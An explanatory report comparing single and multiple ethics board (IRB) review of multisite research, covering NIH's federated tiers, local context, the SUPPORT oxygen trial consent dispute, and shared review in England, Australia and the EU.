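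*Implementing Single IRB Review of Multisite Research* describes the alternative, which NIH called a federated model. From August 2010, the first seven institutions could choose among three tiers. The tiers were based on the degree of reliance, not the study's risk. NIH encouraged all seven to choose the first tier.

| Tier | Who reviewed the study | Institutions | Average days to sign the agreement |
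|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An NIH IRB alone | 3 | 76.3 |
| 2 | The NIH IRB and the local IRB together | 2 | 113.5 |
| 3 | The local IRB, which shared its decisions with NIH and the other sites | 2 | About 82 |

The tier 3 figure is inferred from the overall average of 88.6 days. With so few institutions, one slow legal office could account for the differences.

Institutions that had already relied on an outside IRB were more comfortable with the first tier. One investigator wanted the first tier but could not use it, because the investigator's institution required any outside IRB to belong to an accredited programme, and NIH's programme was not accredited until 2014.

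Shared review worked worst. Both tier 2 institutions found the division of labour confusing and burdensome, and one ended up reviewing everything itself, although the agreement did not require this. They said they would have preferred the NIH board to handle local context on its own. NIH had let each relying institution design its own way of reporting local context, believing this would be easier, but some would have liked a single procedure. These problems are stronger evidence against sharing work without clear roles than against sharing it at all, since the cancer institute reduced duplication partly by making roles clearer.

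The conditions were also favourable, because the seven institutions were experienced research centres, their investigators had agreed to promote the scheme, and NIH paid for one and a half extra staff to support it.

### Why low-risk studies can lose time

Federal rules allow a quicker procedure, called expedited review, for many studies with minimal risk. Most institutions approve these studies in less than two weeks. If three universities want to run a survey together under separate reviews, the researchers apply to all three IRBs at once and have their approvals in two weeks. With a single IRB, they must first agree which university will review the survey and record who will do what. The other two must then supply local information and complete their administrative checks. Even if the ethics review still takes two weeks, these steps add to the total time, and the universities avoid only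 two short reviews.

Setting up a site's reliance on a single board can take much longer than the review. *Key lessons and strategies for implementing single IRB review* (Johnson, Singleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the Trial Innovation Network, an NIH-funded group whose three single IRBs had supported more than 70 studies. In 2021 the median time between inviting a site to rely on one of the boards and receiving the site's application was 95 days, down from 147 in 2018. The board then took about two weeks on average to approve the site. A simple survey should need less preparation than these studies, but using a single board would also save far less review time.

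Legal agreements may cause little of that delay. SMART IRB's Barbara Bierer told the HHS workshop that institutions using its online system took a median of three days to arrange reliance for a study. The remaining work includes gathering information from people who may be new to single-IRB review.

A single IRB saves more effort when a study changes often. One investigator told Corneli and McKenna that an amendment could now take effect at every site at once, whereas with separate boards, some sites might still be using the old protocol. A straightforward survey may never need an amendment, and if it does, each site may still want its own paperwork. A research administrator described a minimal-risk study in which all 50 sites wanted their own approval letters and consent form templates, so one amendment could mean changing 50 forms.

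### What a distant board needs to know

Institutions could give up duplicate review more easily if they trusted the single IRB to learn what it needed about their sites, but the people involved do not fully agree on what it needs. SACHRP (2013) noted that the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the HHS office that oversees these rules, had archived its 1998 guidance on local context and in 2010 had backed the use of one central IRB. A form that SMART IRB later suggested had only three questions on local context, covering relevant state laws, community or cultural differences, and whether people legally became adults at 18.

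Klitzman, Pivovarova and colleagues (2019), in *Local Knowledge and Single IRBs for Multisite Studies*, interviewed 103 chairs, directors, members and staff of 20 single IRBs. They sorted the examples they heard into four kinds:

- Culture and language. One drug study required a high-fat diet and had no fish on the menu, which caused trouble in an area where many participants were Catholics who would not eat meat on Fridays.
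- Geography and money. A payment of $100 might be modest in the San Francisco Bay Area but enough in Mississippi to persuade someone to take a risk they would otherwise refuse. An extra clinic visit might mean a subway ride in New York and a drive of an hour and a half in the country.
- The researchers. A local chair may know which investigators cut corners or already have 20 studies to manage, neither of which need appear on an application.
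- The institution. Hospitals differ in the drugs they stock and in their standards of care, and a religious hospital may not allow a consent form to mention birth control.

Many interviewees nevertheless thought that others exaggerated the importance of local knowledge. One chair suspected that IRBs were protecting their turf and remarked that "everybody has the same Starbucks". The interviewees worked for single IRBs, which gave them a reason to think that single IRBs can cope, although many had also served on local IRBs. None of the four largest for-profit IRBs took part, so the interviews omit some of the boards with the most distant relationship to their sites.

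Dove (2019), in *Requiring a Single IRB for Cooperative Research in the Revised Common Rule*, goes further and calls the argument from local context a red herring. He says nobody has produced evidence that local IRBs are more familiar with research conditions, or that such familiarity improves their reviews. He also argues that a single IRB could obtain any local facts it needed. A panel of experts has since considered whether this happens in practice.

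### The Delphi study

In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. This lets a group exchange reasons without a meeting that the most senior or talkative members might dominate. For their Delphi study *Local context review by single institutional review boards*, Morain, Bollinger and colleagues (2024) recruited 21 people, including leaders of university research protection programmes, investigators, and community representatives who had experience with single IRBs.

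The first round ran in October and November 2023. In February 2024, 20 panel members saw charts of the results and summaries of the comments, then rated the questions again. In the last round, held that spring, 18 members commented on a draft report and answered a few more questions.

By the second round, 18 of the 20 agreed that local context review should protect the rights and welfare of local participants, and 15 that it should ensure compliance with laws and policies. They were almost evenly divided on whether it should assess a study's feasibility (11 in favour) and whether it should promote the quality of research (10). When they had to name the most important goal, 10 chose compliance and 9 chose protecting participants.

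Most of the panel agreed that reviewers should consider all four types of information in the table. They had much less confidence in how reviewers were doing it.

| Type of local information | Panellists who agreed that current processes allowed adequate consideration |
|---|---|
| State and local laws | 16 of 20 |
| The institution | 14 of 20 |
| The investigator and research team | 12 of 20 |
| The participants and local population | 9 of 20 |

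Laws are probably the easiest of these to handle because a hospital can write them down once and send the same list to every board. Which facts about patients matter depends on the study. A shortage of interpreters might rule out a trial that relies on long interviews but hardly affect one that uses leftover blood samples. Panellists said they were unsure which characteristics to consider, who should review them and how to identify them without standard tools. They also said that many IRBs had too few staff to do this work.

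The result is worrying because protecting participants was the goal with the most support, and population characteristics had the least trusted process. But the study measured opinions and did not check whether single IRBs had overlooked facts about patients. A panellist who did not call the process adequate may also have been unsure. Morain and colleagues chose the panel for its expertise, so the 9 out of 20 is not an estimate for all US research professionals. Showing people the group's answers can also encourage them to move towards the majority. The surveys had no room to ask which facts about patients a board should collect, so they offer little help to a single IRB that wants to write a better form.

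### When standard care is not standard everywhere

A competent board can misjudge a risk because ordinary treatment differs between hospitals. In a hypothetical trial, a new drug is compared with an older one, drug A, which the protocol lists as standard care. Doctors at Northside Hospital already give drug A to 95% of these patients, while doctors at Southside Hospital give drug B to 95% of them. Past records suggest that drug A causes serious bleeding in 6% of patients and drug B in 3%.

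A Northside patient who joins the trial and receives drug A gets the treatment they would almost certainly have had anyway. For a typical Southside patient, receiving drug A in the trial doubles the risk of a serious bleed. If 200 Southside patients receive it, about 12 will have one, compared with about six under the hospital's usual care.

The central board sees only the protocol. It concludes that drug A adds no risk and approves one consent form, saying that patients who do not get the new drug will receive the usual treatment, which is true at Northside but not at Southside. The three-question form would not reveal the problem, because the hospitals may have the same state laws, similar communities and the same age of majority.

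A better question would be how each hospital treated its last 50 eligible patients. With the answer, the board could leave Southside out, allow drug B as the comparison there, or explain the change of treatment in the consent form and watch more closely for bleeding. It might still decide that the trial was reasonable at Southside, since drug A could have benefits that outweigh the bleeding, but it would have weighed the risk to Southside's patients first.

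Johnson and colleagues encountered several studies in which usual care differed between sites, so the single IRB had to weigh risks and benefits separately for each site and change the wording of the consent forms. The protocols generally did not mention the differences, and the board often learned of them by chance from talking to site staff. One reason, according to OHRP's *Session II* (2020), is that researchers may not think such differences are worth mentioning.

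Keeping every local IRB would not necessarily solve this. Jonathan Green, who directs the office that oversees NIH's in-house research on people, told the HHS workshop that IRBs struggle to know what usual care is even at their own hospitals. He wanted both local and single IRBs to require data on usual care from each site. This partly supports Dove, because protecting the Southside patients depends on a fact about treatment, and a distant board can use that fact as well as a local one if it asks for it.

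The Trial Innovation Network now asks each institution to fill in a general profile once, covering local laws, required consent wording and its population. For every study, the institution's research office then reports on matters such as standards of care, and the investigator describes any differences in how the site will recruit patients or obtain consent. The boards add questions for particular studies. Johnson and colleagues say that the answers still vary in quality and are hard to keep up to date during a study. They would prefer investigators to identify differences in care while writing the protocol, so that the board could deal with them all at the start. StrokeNet's IRB chair already raises these differences with lead investigators at that stage.

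### The argument over exemptions

Dove cites an analysis of public comments on the Common Rule proposal that found 60% of respondents opposed the single-IRB requirement. Now that the requirement is in force, much of the argument is about which studies should get exceptions. NIH can make exceptions for individual studies as well as for categories, while OHRP makes them only for categories, so a study subject to both sets of rules can get conflicting decisions.

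Participants in the 2022 workshop wanted more exceptions to the one-board rule. Besides low-risk research, they suggested studies in which sites do different things, for example when one site gives patients an experimental drug and another only takes scans. They also suggested studies whose risks could change with local practice or law, and emergency research without prior consent. Researchers planning an emergency study must consult the communities where it will take place, which is difficult for one board to do in many cities at once.

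The Delphi panel agreed that some exemptions should exist but not on what they should be. It began with 13 types of study, and by the second round only non-clinical research in which the sites do different things had majority support, with 12 votes out of 20. Eight panellists would have exempted studies of unique ethnic or religious groups, and seven would have exempted emergency research without consent. Each of the six types that reached the second round had at least one panellist strongly in favour and one strongly against.

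In the last round, 11 of 18 preferred to decide exemptions case by case. This approach would suit a trial with an unusual local risk, where the details matter. It makes less sense for a survey that a local IRB could approve in two weeks, because the researchers could wait that long just to hear whether they were exempt. Exempting a whole category avoids the extra decision, but it would cover some studies that would do better with one board.

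Johnson and colleagues suggest that the rule's threshold could rise from two sites to, for example, five. Researchers could tell immediately whether they were exempt, and small studies would avoid the set-up work. But the number of sites is a poor guide to risk. A harmless survey at five universities would still need a single IRB, while a four-hospital trial of a dangerous drug could go back to four separate reviews.

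## The SUPPORT trial: one disputed consent form, many ethics boards

Hospitals that repeat a single IRB's review often hope to catch a risk that others have missed. The SUPPORT trial, a US study of oxygen treatment for very premature babies, is a rare chance to see whether many boards catch such risks, because at least 23 local IRBs reviewed it, years before the one-board rule. In 2013 federal officials found similar faults in the consent forms that 23 boards had approved, though many research ethics experts thought the officials were wrong.

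### Two oxygen targets and one template

Premature babies often need extra oxygen. Too much can cause retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease that sometimes leads to blindness, while too little can damage the brain or kill. Hospitals cut back on oxygen in the 1950s after trials linked it to the eye disease, and blindness fell sharply. But HHS cites a 1973 analysis suggesting that the cutback may have caused some 16 deaths for each baby whose sight it saved. Hospitals then relaxed the limits.

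When SUPPORT began, the participating hospitals generally kept a baby's oxygen saturation (the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen) between 85% and 95%. Doctors disagreed about where in that range to aim. Between 2004 and 2009, the researchers randomly assigned about 1,300 babies at roughly 22 sites to a target of either 85–89% or 91–95%. They expected more babies in the lower-target group to survive without severe eye disease.

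The researchers altered the monitors so that staff would not know which group a baby was in. Staff aimed for a reading of 88–92% for every baby, but a reading of 90% meant a true level of about 87% in the low group and 93% in the high group.

The University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB) led this part of the trial, and the sites based their consent forms on a shared template of two and a half pages. Parents read that the trial might reduce their baby's need for eye surgery, but the template listed no risk from either oxygen target. It described all the treatments as standard care and concluded that "there is no predictable increase in risk for your baby". The risk section of the trial's protocol listed none for the oxygen comparison either. A reviewer had to turn to the background section to learn that restricting oxygen might harm a baby's brain.

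### What parents read at different hospitals

Some sites changed the template's wording. Michael Carome and Sidney Wolfe compared 22 of the approved forms in *Public Citizen*, published by the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. They worked for the advocacy group Public Citizen, which had condemned the trial. Both also contributed to a later analysis of the forms by Cortés-Puch, Wesley and colleagues (2016), *Usual Care and Informed Consent in Clinical Trials of Oxygen Management*. The table combines the two counts.

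| What parents could read | Forms, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Death was a risk of taking part | 0 |
| Eye disease was a risk of the high target | 2 |
| The monitors would give staff altered readings | 11 |
| The trial brought no predictable increase in risk | 11 |
| The oxygen targets were standard care, usual care or some units' preferred approach | 20 |

At UAB, the only risk listed for the oxygen comparison was that the monitor's sensor might damage the baby's skin.

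According to the consent form at Tufts Medical Center in Boston, the hospital normally kept babies' oxygen saturation between 88% and 94%. If the trial hit its targets, a baby enrolled at Tufts had more than a one in four chance of being between 85% and 88%, levels the hospital usually avoided. The Tufts board therefore had the kind of information about usual care that the distant board lacked in the Northside and Southside example, but it still approved a form that did not mention death.

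Cortés-Puch and colleagues looked for hospitals that used the low target in ordinary care and found almost none. Of the more than 100 centres that had reported their practice, all but one set an upper limit of at least 92%. Babies' actual levels also tended to be near or above the top of the intended range. One of the surveys, of 120 US units, appeared in 2004, the year the trial began, so a board could have checked the claim about standard care.

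### The federal finding and its critics

An outside complaint led to the finding. According to HHS OIG, the health department's inspector general, OHRP received an email about the trial in May 2011, a year after the researchers published their results. In the low group, 19.9% of babies died before leaving hospital, compared with 16.2% in the high group. Among survivors, 8.6% of the low group and 17.9% of the high group developed severe eye disease.

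In March 2013, OHRP told UAB that its consent form had failed to describe the reasonably foreseeable risks of blindness, brain damage and death. OHRP based this argument on the trial's design, not its results. Outside the trial, doctors could aim for any oxygen saturation between 85% and 95%, while the trial assigned half the babies to the bottom of that range and half to the top. Joining therefore changed how much oxygen many babies received, and the researchers were running the trial because they thought the amount might affect eyesight and survival.

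*The OHRP and SUPPORT* (Wilfond, Magnus and colleagues, 2013), a letter from 46 scholars and leaders in bioethics and paediatrics, called the finding a "substantive error" and urged OHRP to withdraw it. One of the 46, the paediatrician John Lantos, argued in the Hastings Center's *Public Citizen and Misinformed Consent in Neonatal Intensive Care* that nobody had evidence that joining the trial would increase the risks of blindness, brain injury and death that extreme prematurity already carries. A large meta-analysis before the trial had found no difference in deaths between restricted and liberal oxygen. In his view, a form that warned of extra deaths would have misinformed parents.

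Lantos added that 16% to 20% of the babies in SUPPORT died, compared with 24% of similar US babies outside such studies. That comparison is weak evidence. Several of the trial's investigators had discussed whether the enrolled babies were representative, and a low overall death rate can hide a difference between the trial's two groups.

His point about what people knew beforehand is stronger, and OHRP (2013) conceded part of it in a second letter that June. OHRP accepted that no clear recent evidence had linked oxygen levels within the 85–95% range to differences in survival. It also said that the disclosure rule was hard to apply to trials of standard treatments and that it had never questioned whether the trial's design was ethical. It suspended its action against UAB, but maintained that parents should have heard about doctors' concerns over low oxygen because they were a core reason for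 the trial.

OHRP pointed to the consent form from New Zealand, which ran one of four similar trials. In 2005, that form told parents that too little oxygen for long periods might increase the risk of their baby dying. OHRP said similar wording at UAB would probably have avoided the finding on death and brain damage. The New Zealand trial's principal investigator, Brian Darlow, nevertheless signed the letter defending SUPPORT. His support isn't necessarily inconsistent with his own trial's wording, because a form can leave out useful information without breaking the rules.

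Joel Frader, who had signed the letter against OHRP's finding, also saw room for improvement. He thought investigators should tell parents about a possible additional risk, as the law professor Lois Shepherd noted in the Hastings Center's *Dozens of Bioethicists Air Views on SUPPORT Study Controversy*. Shepherd had helped organise an opposing letter, with 45 signatories, in support of OHRP.

Later evidence supported the doctors who had been worried about the low target. *Strategies for the prevention of bronchopulmonary dysplasia* reports a combined analysis of all five trials, in which the risk of death was 17% higher with the low target (95% confidence interval 4% to 31%). This result cannot show what a board should have foreseen in 2004.

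OHRP published draft guidance on such trials in October 2014 and still cited only that draft when it closed the UAB case in May 2025. The closing letter, available from HHS, refers to "widespread differences in viewpoints" about which risks researchers must disclose. It neither withdraws nor reaffirms the 2013 finding.

### The lawsuit

The courts did not settle the question either. The families of three babies sued the lead researcher, members of the UAB board and the company that made the monitors. Two of the babies, both in the low group, developed neurological problems. The third, in the high group, developed retinopathy but did not permanently lose sight.

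A federal district court ruled against the families without a trial, and an appeals court agreed. Alabama law required the families to show that the study had probably caused the injuries, but their own expert would say only that it had significantly increased the risk. In 2017 Alabama's Supreme Court declined to say whether people claiming a lack of informed consent must also prove an injury. The appeals court had to predict the answer and concluded that proof of injury was required, so the families lost without a ruling on whether the consent forms were adequate.

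An essay from the Hastings Center argues that the outcome does not vindicate the trial, because families could not meet this standard of proof unless the study had more than doubled the risk. Even if the low target caused the whole difference in death rates between the SUPPORT groups, it accounted for about 19% of deaths in the low group (3.7 of every 19.9). No family could have used those figures to show that the target had probably caused their own child's death.

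### Menikoff's argument against many boards

Hahn and colleagues cite Jerry Menikoff's 2010 warning about diffuse responsibility, which implies that each of SUPPORT's boards may have left it to the others to find problems.

Menikoff, then OHRP's director, also argued that individual boards have little power. Getz (2011), in *Frustration with IRB Bureaucracy & Despotism*, explains that a board with serious concerns about a trial's design usually withdraws from the study or is dropped by the sponsor. The protocol stays the same, and participants at the other sites face the risk that the board objected to.

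SUPPORT is consistent with the warning about responsibility but does not prove it. The boards could have been right about the forms. If the forms were at fault, 23 independent boards would almost certainly not all have missed it, so they probably shared a reason for missing it. That reason could have been a diffuse sense of responsibility, but it could equally have been the common template or a widespread belief that both targets were standard care.

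The local boards' lack of power explains less, because the dispute was about the consent form, which a board could change for its own site without anyone rewriting the protocol. The forms differed between sites, which suggests that sites had some freedom to make such changes. Menikoff's argument would apply better if the boards had wanted to change the oxygen targets.

There is reason to be careful with the figure of 23 approvals, because a hospital whose board rejected the trial would not have become a site, and its objection would not appear in a comparison of approved forms. Doctors could also decline to take part before a board was involved. OHRP quotes a 2003 commentary by experts planning this group of trials, who expected some units to refuse to join because they considered oxygen saturation levels above 90% mandatory.

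### If one board had decided for every site

If UAB's board had reviewed the trial for every site, all parents might have received a form that listed skin damage as the only risk of the oxygen comparison. In that case, parents at the two hospitals whose forms listed eye disease would have lost that warning.

Suppose instead that the single board had been chosen at random from the 22 in the comparison. There would have been a 9% chance that every site's form listed eye disease as a risk of the high target, and a 91% chance that none did. The expected share of sites with the warning would have been 9%, the same as under local review. None of the 22 forms warned about death, so choosing a board at random would not have added that warning.

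That calculation assumes a board behaves the same way whether it acts alone or alongside 22 others. Menikoff would expect a board with sole responsibility to read more carefully. This is plausible, but the SUPPORT case is not a test of it. A single board would have had a clearer advantage once somebody spotted a problem, because it could have changed the form for every site. The two local forms that listed eye disease helped only the parents at those hospitals.

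### How much boards differ on the same study

Spellecy and May (2012) cite evidence that US ethics boards differ in how they apply federal rules, how long they take and what they decide. Getz gives the example of a general brochure about clinical trials from a charity he chaired. All 12 boards that reviewed it suggested changes, but only one rejected it, saying the word "hope" was coercive.

Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, found much more agreement among 14 hospitals. The study they followed asked 716 nurses to record everyday problems on their wards, such as failures in equipment or supplies, and did not involve patients directly. A coordinating centre in San Antonio sent every hospital a standard protocol, consent form and model application that the centre's own board had already approved.

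All 14 sites obtained approval without changes to the protocol or the consent form. Twelve were approved through expedited review and two by a full committee. Twelve sites had to obtain written consent, while two could accept verbal consent. Approval took an average of 14 business days, but the hospitals had first taken an average of 45 to submit their applications. The centre had strongly encouraged all the hospitals to accept the San Antonio board's approval instead of conducting their own reviews, but only one did.

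This was an easy case, with little risk and a good set of model documents. It shows that separate boards can agree, but not that they would agree about a drug trial. The shared documents also make the agreement less informative, because thirteen boards may have approved the same consent form either because each judged it sound or because none saw much reason to rewrite a form another board had accepted. A template could also have made the SUPPORT consent forms more alike without improving them.

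Two of the boards that used expedited review asked about the security of the study's database, and they approved the study after the coordinating centre answered. Every site shared the database, so the answers to these local questions could have been useful to all of them.

### Why agreement does not show who was right

Two of the 22 SUPPORT forms picked at random had a 48% chance of matching on whether they disclosed the altered monitors, an 83% chance on whether they listed eye disease as a risk of the high target, and a 100% chance on whether they listed death, which none did. By this measure, the boards were most consistent in omitting death, one of the most serious faults that OHRP alleged. The two boards that approved a warning about eye disease made the group less consistent.

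Those two boards came closer than the others to what OHRP later required. But if Lantos is right, they warned parents about a risk that the trial did not increase. A 2012 commentary quoted by HHS took a third view, criticising 18 boards for requiring consent at all, since doctors routinely used these treatments without it. The boards agreed to the same extent whichever view is right, so their level of agreement cannot be used to choose between the views.

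Disagreement between boards is just as hard to interpret. Local differences in treatment could justify different consent forms, but not different decisions about the brochure, because "hope" means much the same at every hospital. At least one board must have been wrong about whether the word was reason to reject the brochure. It was probably the one that objected, but being outnumbered 11 to one does not prove it was wrong.

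To measure whether boards decide correctly, researchers would need an answer that came from outside the boards they were testing. A panel could decide in advance which risks a consent form must mention, then give the same protocol to many boards and count the omissions. For SUPPORT, the panel might have split, given that 46 experts signed one letter and 45 signed the other. Planting an undisputed error, such as a drug dose ten times too high, would avoid this disagreement, but it would test only whether boards catch obvious mistakes.

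## England, Australia and the European Union: shared review and site review

The US rule names one board to review the ethics of a study, but hospitals there still disagree about what else they should check. England, Australia and the European Union have made these other checks a formal part of the process. All three use federated review, but they divide the work differently.

| | England | Australia | European Union (drug trials) |
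|---|---|---|---|
| Settled once | Ethics, governance and legal checks | Ethics | The scientific case, including the balance of benefit and risk |
| Settled separately | Each hospital confirms that it can run the study | Each site makes its own governance assessment | Each country reviews consent forms, sites and investigators |
| Can run in parallel | The ethics review and the national legal check, while hospitals prepare | The ethics review and the site assessments, although sites cannot authorise a study before its ethics approval | The joint scientific part and the national parts |

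### England: from permission to confirmation

The UK had a single ethics opinion for all sites well before England's 2016 reform. *Experiences of recruiting to a pilot trial* gives the dates for one trial from that period, of cardiac rehabilitation for bowel cancer patients at three UK sites. The researchers applied for ethics approval on 20 January 2013 and had it by 22 February. They had asked each site's research office for permission at the same time, as was normal. Permission took 45 days at the first site, 331 at the second and 359 at the third. The third site's application had gone to the wrong person, who did not deal with it, and it reached the right person only months later. The research managers also asked for different information.

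In 2016 the Health Research Authority (HRA), the national body for health research in England, introduced a combined approval. It replaced each hospital's own check of legal compliance, as Barnett, Campbell and colleagues (2016) note in *The high costs of getting ethical and site-specific approvals for multi-centre research*. If the rehabilitation trial were proposed in England today, an ethics committee would review it while HRA staff checked its governance and legal arrangements. The hospitals could prepare during these reviews. Each would then confirm its "capacity and capability", meaning that it had the staff, space and equipment and had agreed terms with the sponsor, the organisation responsible for the trial.

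Even then the site may not be ready to recruit. *Letter on Predicting the number of sites needed* lists other steps for a UK trial, including pharmacy approval, a log of which staff will do which tasks, and a visit to open the site. Grant applications often allow three months for all this, according to the letter.

Before the reform, *Opening research sites in multicentre clinical trials within the UK* welcomed the plan for a single application but was cautious about how much difference it would make. Hospitals also needed a way to cover the extra cost of treating patients in trials, and clinical staff needed help fitting trials into their work. Figures from *Lessons learnt recruiting to a multi-site UK cohort study*, also from before the reform, support that caution. One centre approved the study in 13 days but took a further 154 days to recruit its first patient. A second centre took 97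 days from selection to approval, then recruited its first patient within 22 days.

Hospitals could still be slow after the reform. *Why are organisational approvals needed for low-risk staff studies in the UK?* reports that, in a survey of health workers, the median time from first contacting a local collaborator to recruiting the first participant was 147.5 days. The longest waits were for hospital organisations to assess their capacity and capability and then agree to take part. A staff survey needs much less from a hospital than a drug trial does, so a shortage of equipment or beds is unlikely to explain the delays. Approval times varied between organisations, and the researchers suggest that some may have interpreted the national guidance differently.

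Ethics review, by contrast, is now fast. In 2025 it took a record low of 29 days for commercially sponsored studies, against a target of 60, even though total applications rose by 3.1%. These HRA figures, reported in the NHS R&D Forum's *Applications reviewed faster than ever in 2025* (2026), cover review by ethics committees but not the time hospitals then take to open a study.

Drug trials also need permission from the UK's medicines regulator. The UK now combines that decision with the ethics review, and *Requirements and special considerations for drug trials with children across six jurisdictions* credits this change with speeding up both. New clinical trial regulations, in force since 28 April 2026, put the combined review into law. The 2025 figures predate these regulations, so they are only a baseline for judging their effect.

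### Australia: one ethics approval, many authorisations

Australia's scheme is called National Mutual Acceptance. In 2007 New South Wales began allowing one committee to approve a study for several sites. In 2013 four states agreed to accept one another's ethics reviews of clinical trials, and in 2015 they extended this to other human research, with exceptions including research at universities and private hospitals. Every state and territory had joined by early 2021.

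A registry of eating disorder treatment is one example of how the scheme works. According to *The Australia and New Zealand clinical quality registry*, a committee in the Hunter New England health district reviewed one main ethics application covering both public and private clinics. Each public clinic then needed its own research governance office to approve a site-specific application, but did not need another hospital ethics review. Site-specific applications generally cover recruitment, data security, budgets, use of resources and legal matters.

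Some differences between states remain. According to the NSW Office for Health and Medical Research's *National Mutual Acceptance*, researchers must complete an extra module for studies in Victoria and another for studies in Western Australia.

Barnett and colleagues measured the cost of ethics and site approvals for two studies that the scheme did not cover. One surveyed hand hygiene practices in 50 hospitals and needed approval from 24 ethics committees. Staff time spent on both kinds of approval cost about A$348,000, or 38% of the study's budget. The other was a trial of hospital cleaning that involved 11 hospitals and 11 committees. Its approvals cost A$25,000, or 2% of the budget. Repeat work took up 75% of approval time in the first study. In the second, repeat ethics forms and site approvals together took up 90%.

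The difference in cost per hospital, A$6,960 against A$2,300, may partly reflect what the team learned from the first study. The first figure is also less reliable because the researchers estimated it afterwards. Neither figure includes the time of committee members or hospital staff.

Mutual acceptance removes the repeated ethics reviews but not the site applications. The Clinical Trials Project Reference Group's *Clinical Trials in Australian Public Health Institutions 2018-19 (NAS 4 report)* (2020) has the best national data on how long each step took.

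| Clinical trials in Australian public health organisations, 2018–19 | Mean days | Number measured |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics submission to approval | 88 | 710 trials |
| The same, excluding time spent waiting for researchers to answer questions | 56 | 665 trials |
| Ethics approval to site authorisation | 118 | 693 site applications |
| Valid site application to site authorisation | 18 | 700 site applications |
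| Ethics submission to first site's authorisation | 159 | 460 trials |

Governance offices took an average of 18 days to authorise a site once they had a valid application, but authorisation came an average of 118 days after ethics approval. For about 100 of those days, the site either had not applied or had not supplied everything the office required. Most states had a policy of running the ethics and site steps together, but the reference group concluded that this often did not happen. Some of this delay is harmless, because researchers sometimes add a site months after a trial has started elsewhere.

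The group considered time to first recruitment the best measure but lacked the data, so it used time to the first site's authorisation instead. It also could not cleanly compare the results with earlier years, because more states had begun to contribute figures.

The NSW Office for Health and Medical Research's *Metrics Activity Report for NSW PHOs* (2019) shows that ethics committees in New South Wales completed 81% of reviews within 60 days in the second half of 2016 and 91% two years later. Over the same period, the share of site authorisations completed within 30 days rose from 82% to 90%. In South Western Sydney, that share rose from 16% to 92%, so a site office can improve a great deal without handing its work to a central body.

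Those figures excluded the time researchers took to answer questions, but the state later began to count every day. The NSW Office for Health and Medical Research's *Metrics Activity Report for NSW PHOs* (2024) reports that, counted this way, ethics approval took an average of 54 days for 245 studies in the second quarter of 2024, and site authorisation took 45 days for 576 applications. At those speeds, a study would wait 99 days if one step followed the other and as few as 54 if they overlapped completely. But the count for site authorisation starts only when the site application arrives, so it would exclude much of the 100-day gap in the national figures.

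### Australia's planned one-stop system

Australian governments now want to replace the separate state and territory systems with one platform for ethics approval and site authorisation, the National One Stop Shop. Australian Clinical Trials' *National One Stop Shop for health and medical research* explains that researchers would use it to choose an ethics committee, apply for approval and track each site's authorisation.

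The platform exists only as a proof of concept. *Recognising International Clinical Trials Day* (2026), a newsletter from the Inter-Governmental Policy Reform Group (IGPRG), reports that the 2026–27 federal budget provided A$15.8 million for the wider reforms, including the search for a company to build the platform. In August, IGPRG (2026) reported that the search was under way and that building could take 18 months or more after the search ended. Even if governments chose a company in December 2026, the platform would probably not be ready before mid-2028.

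The group also plans to accredit ethics committees so that any health study in Australia can rely on a single ethics decision. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *National Clinical Trials Governance Framework* already describes mutual acceptance as the "former" scheme and accreditation as its replacement. But in August the group was still revising the accreditation standards and had not yet appointed an organisation to help design the accreditation scheme.

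A shared platform should save a lot of retyping, since Barnett and colleagues found that much of the information on the site form was already in the ethics application. The platform will not by itself reduce the number of people who have to agree.

### The European Union: a joint part and a national part

The EU divides drug-trial applications by subject. Under the old directive, a sponsor applied separately in each country, usually on paper, and the countries often asked different questions. Sponsors then had to reconcile the answers or write special versions of their documents for some countries, according to *Evaluation of clinical trials on medicinal products by ethics committees*. A new regulation has applied since 31 January 2022 in the 27 EU members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

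EU-SolidAct, a COVID-19 trial platform run by Oslo University Hospital, has operated under both the old EU directive and the new regulation. *Experiences and challenges with the new European Clinical Trials Regulation* reports that the platform's first trial was approved in 14 countries in spring 2021, through a voluntary scheme for coordinating applications under the directive. The researchers moved the platform to the new system in March 2022 and applied to add another drug the next month.

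For a drug trial in several EU countries, the sponsor files one set of documents through an EU website. One country leads the assessment of Part I, which includes the trial protocol, the evidence on the drug, and the balance of benefit and risk, and the other countries contribute. Each country assesses Part II for itself, including the consent forms in its own language and the suitability of its sites and investigators. The two assessments can run at the same time. The regulation allows 45 days for each once the lead country has accepted the application as complete, with extra time for questions. If France asks for a clearer consent form, the sponsor can change the French form without reopening the protocol in Spain.

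*Embracing the European Regulation in The Netherlands* describes a Dutch form on which a hospital declares that it is suitable for a trial and able to run it. Site documents belong in Part II, so this check comes before the country's decision, whereas an Australian site gives its authorisation after ethics approval. A slow hospital could therefore delay a national application, unless the sponsor left it out and added it later. Authorisation does not replace the contract between the sponsor and the hospital.

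The Dutch paper reports an average authorisation time of 152 days under the old directive and attributes a 25% fall in trial authorisations between 2007 and 2011 to that directive. A fair test of the new regulation would need equivalent times for similar trials, measured until the first participant joins.

Universities and hospitals that sponsor their own trials had difficulty at first. *First experiences with the implementation of EU Regulation 536/2014 (CTR)* reports that they had to rework their procedures completely, find the staff to do it, and transfer any trial that would still be running after January 2025. That deadline has passed, so some of this burden was temporary. In 2026, *ATMPs in oncology*, a review of cell therapies for cancer, described the two-part procedure as the operational core of European trial regulation.

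### Whether the delay moved to the sites

The evidence fits the explanation that site delays were there all along and became the main obstacle once ethics review improved. The rehabilitation trial waited almost a year for two of its sites in 2013, before the HRA's reform. In New South Wales, both ethics reviews and site authorisations became faster between 2016 and 2018, whereas site authorisations would have become slower if shared ethics review had simply pushed delay onto the sites.

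Crosby, Malavisi and colleagues (2023), in *Factors influencing the time to ethics and governance approvals for clinical trials*, examined 150 site openings between 2013 and 2021, 84% of them in Australia. Ethics approval took a median of 48 days and governance approval a median of 34, together only about a third of the 234 days it took to open a site after first contacting it.

| Median days | With mutual acceptance | Without it |
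|---|---|---|
| Ethics submission to approval | 34 | 67 |
| First contact to site opening | 230 | 236 |

Sites with mutual acceptance received ethics approval 33 days sooner but opened only six days sooner. The pattern was similar in the US reproductive medicine network, where a faster board did not lead to an earlier start.

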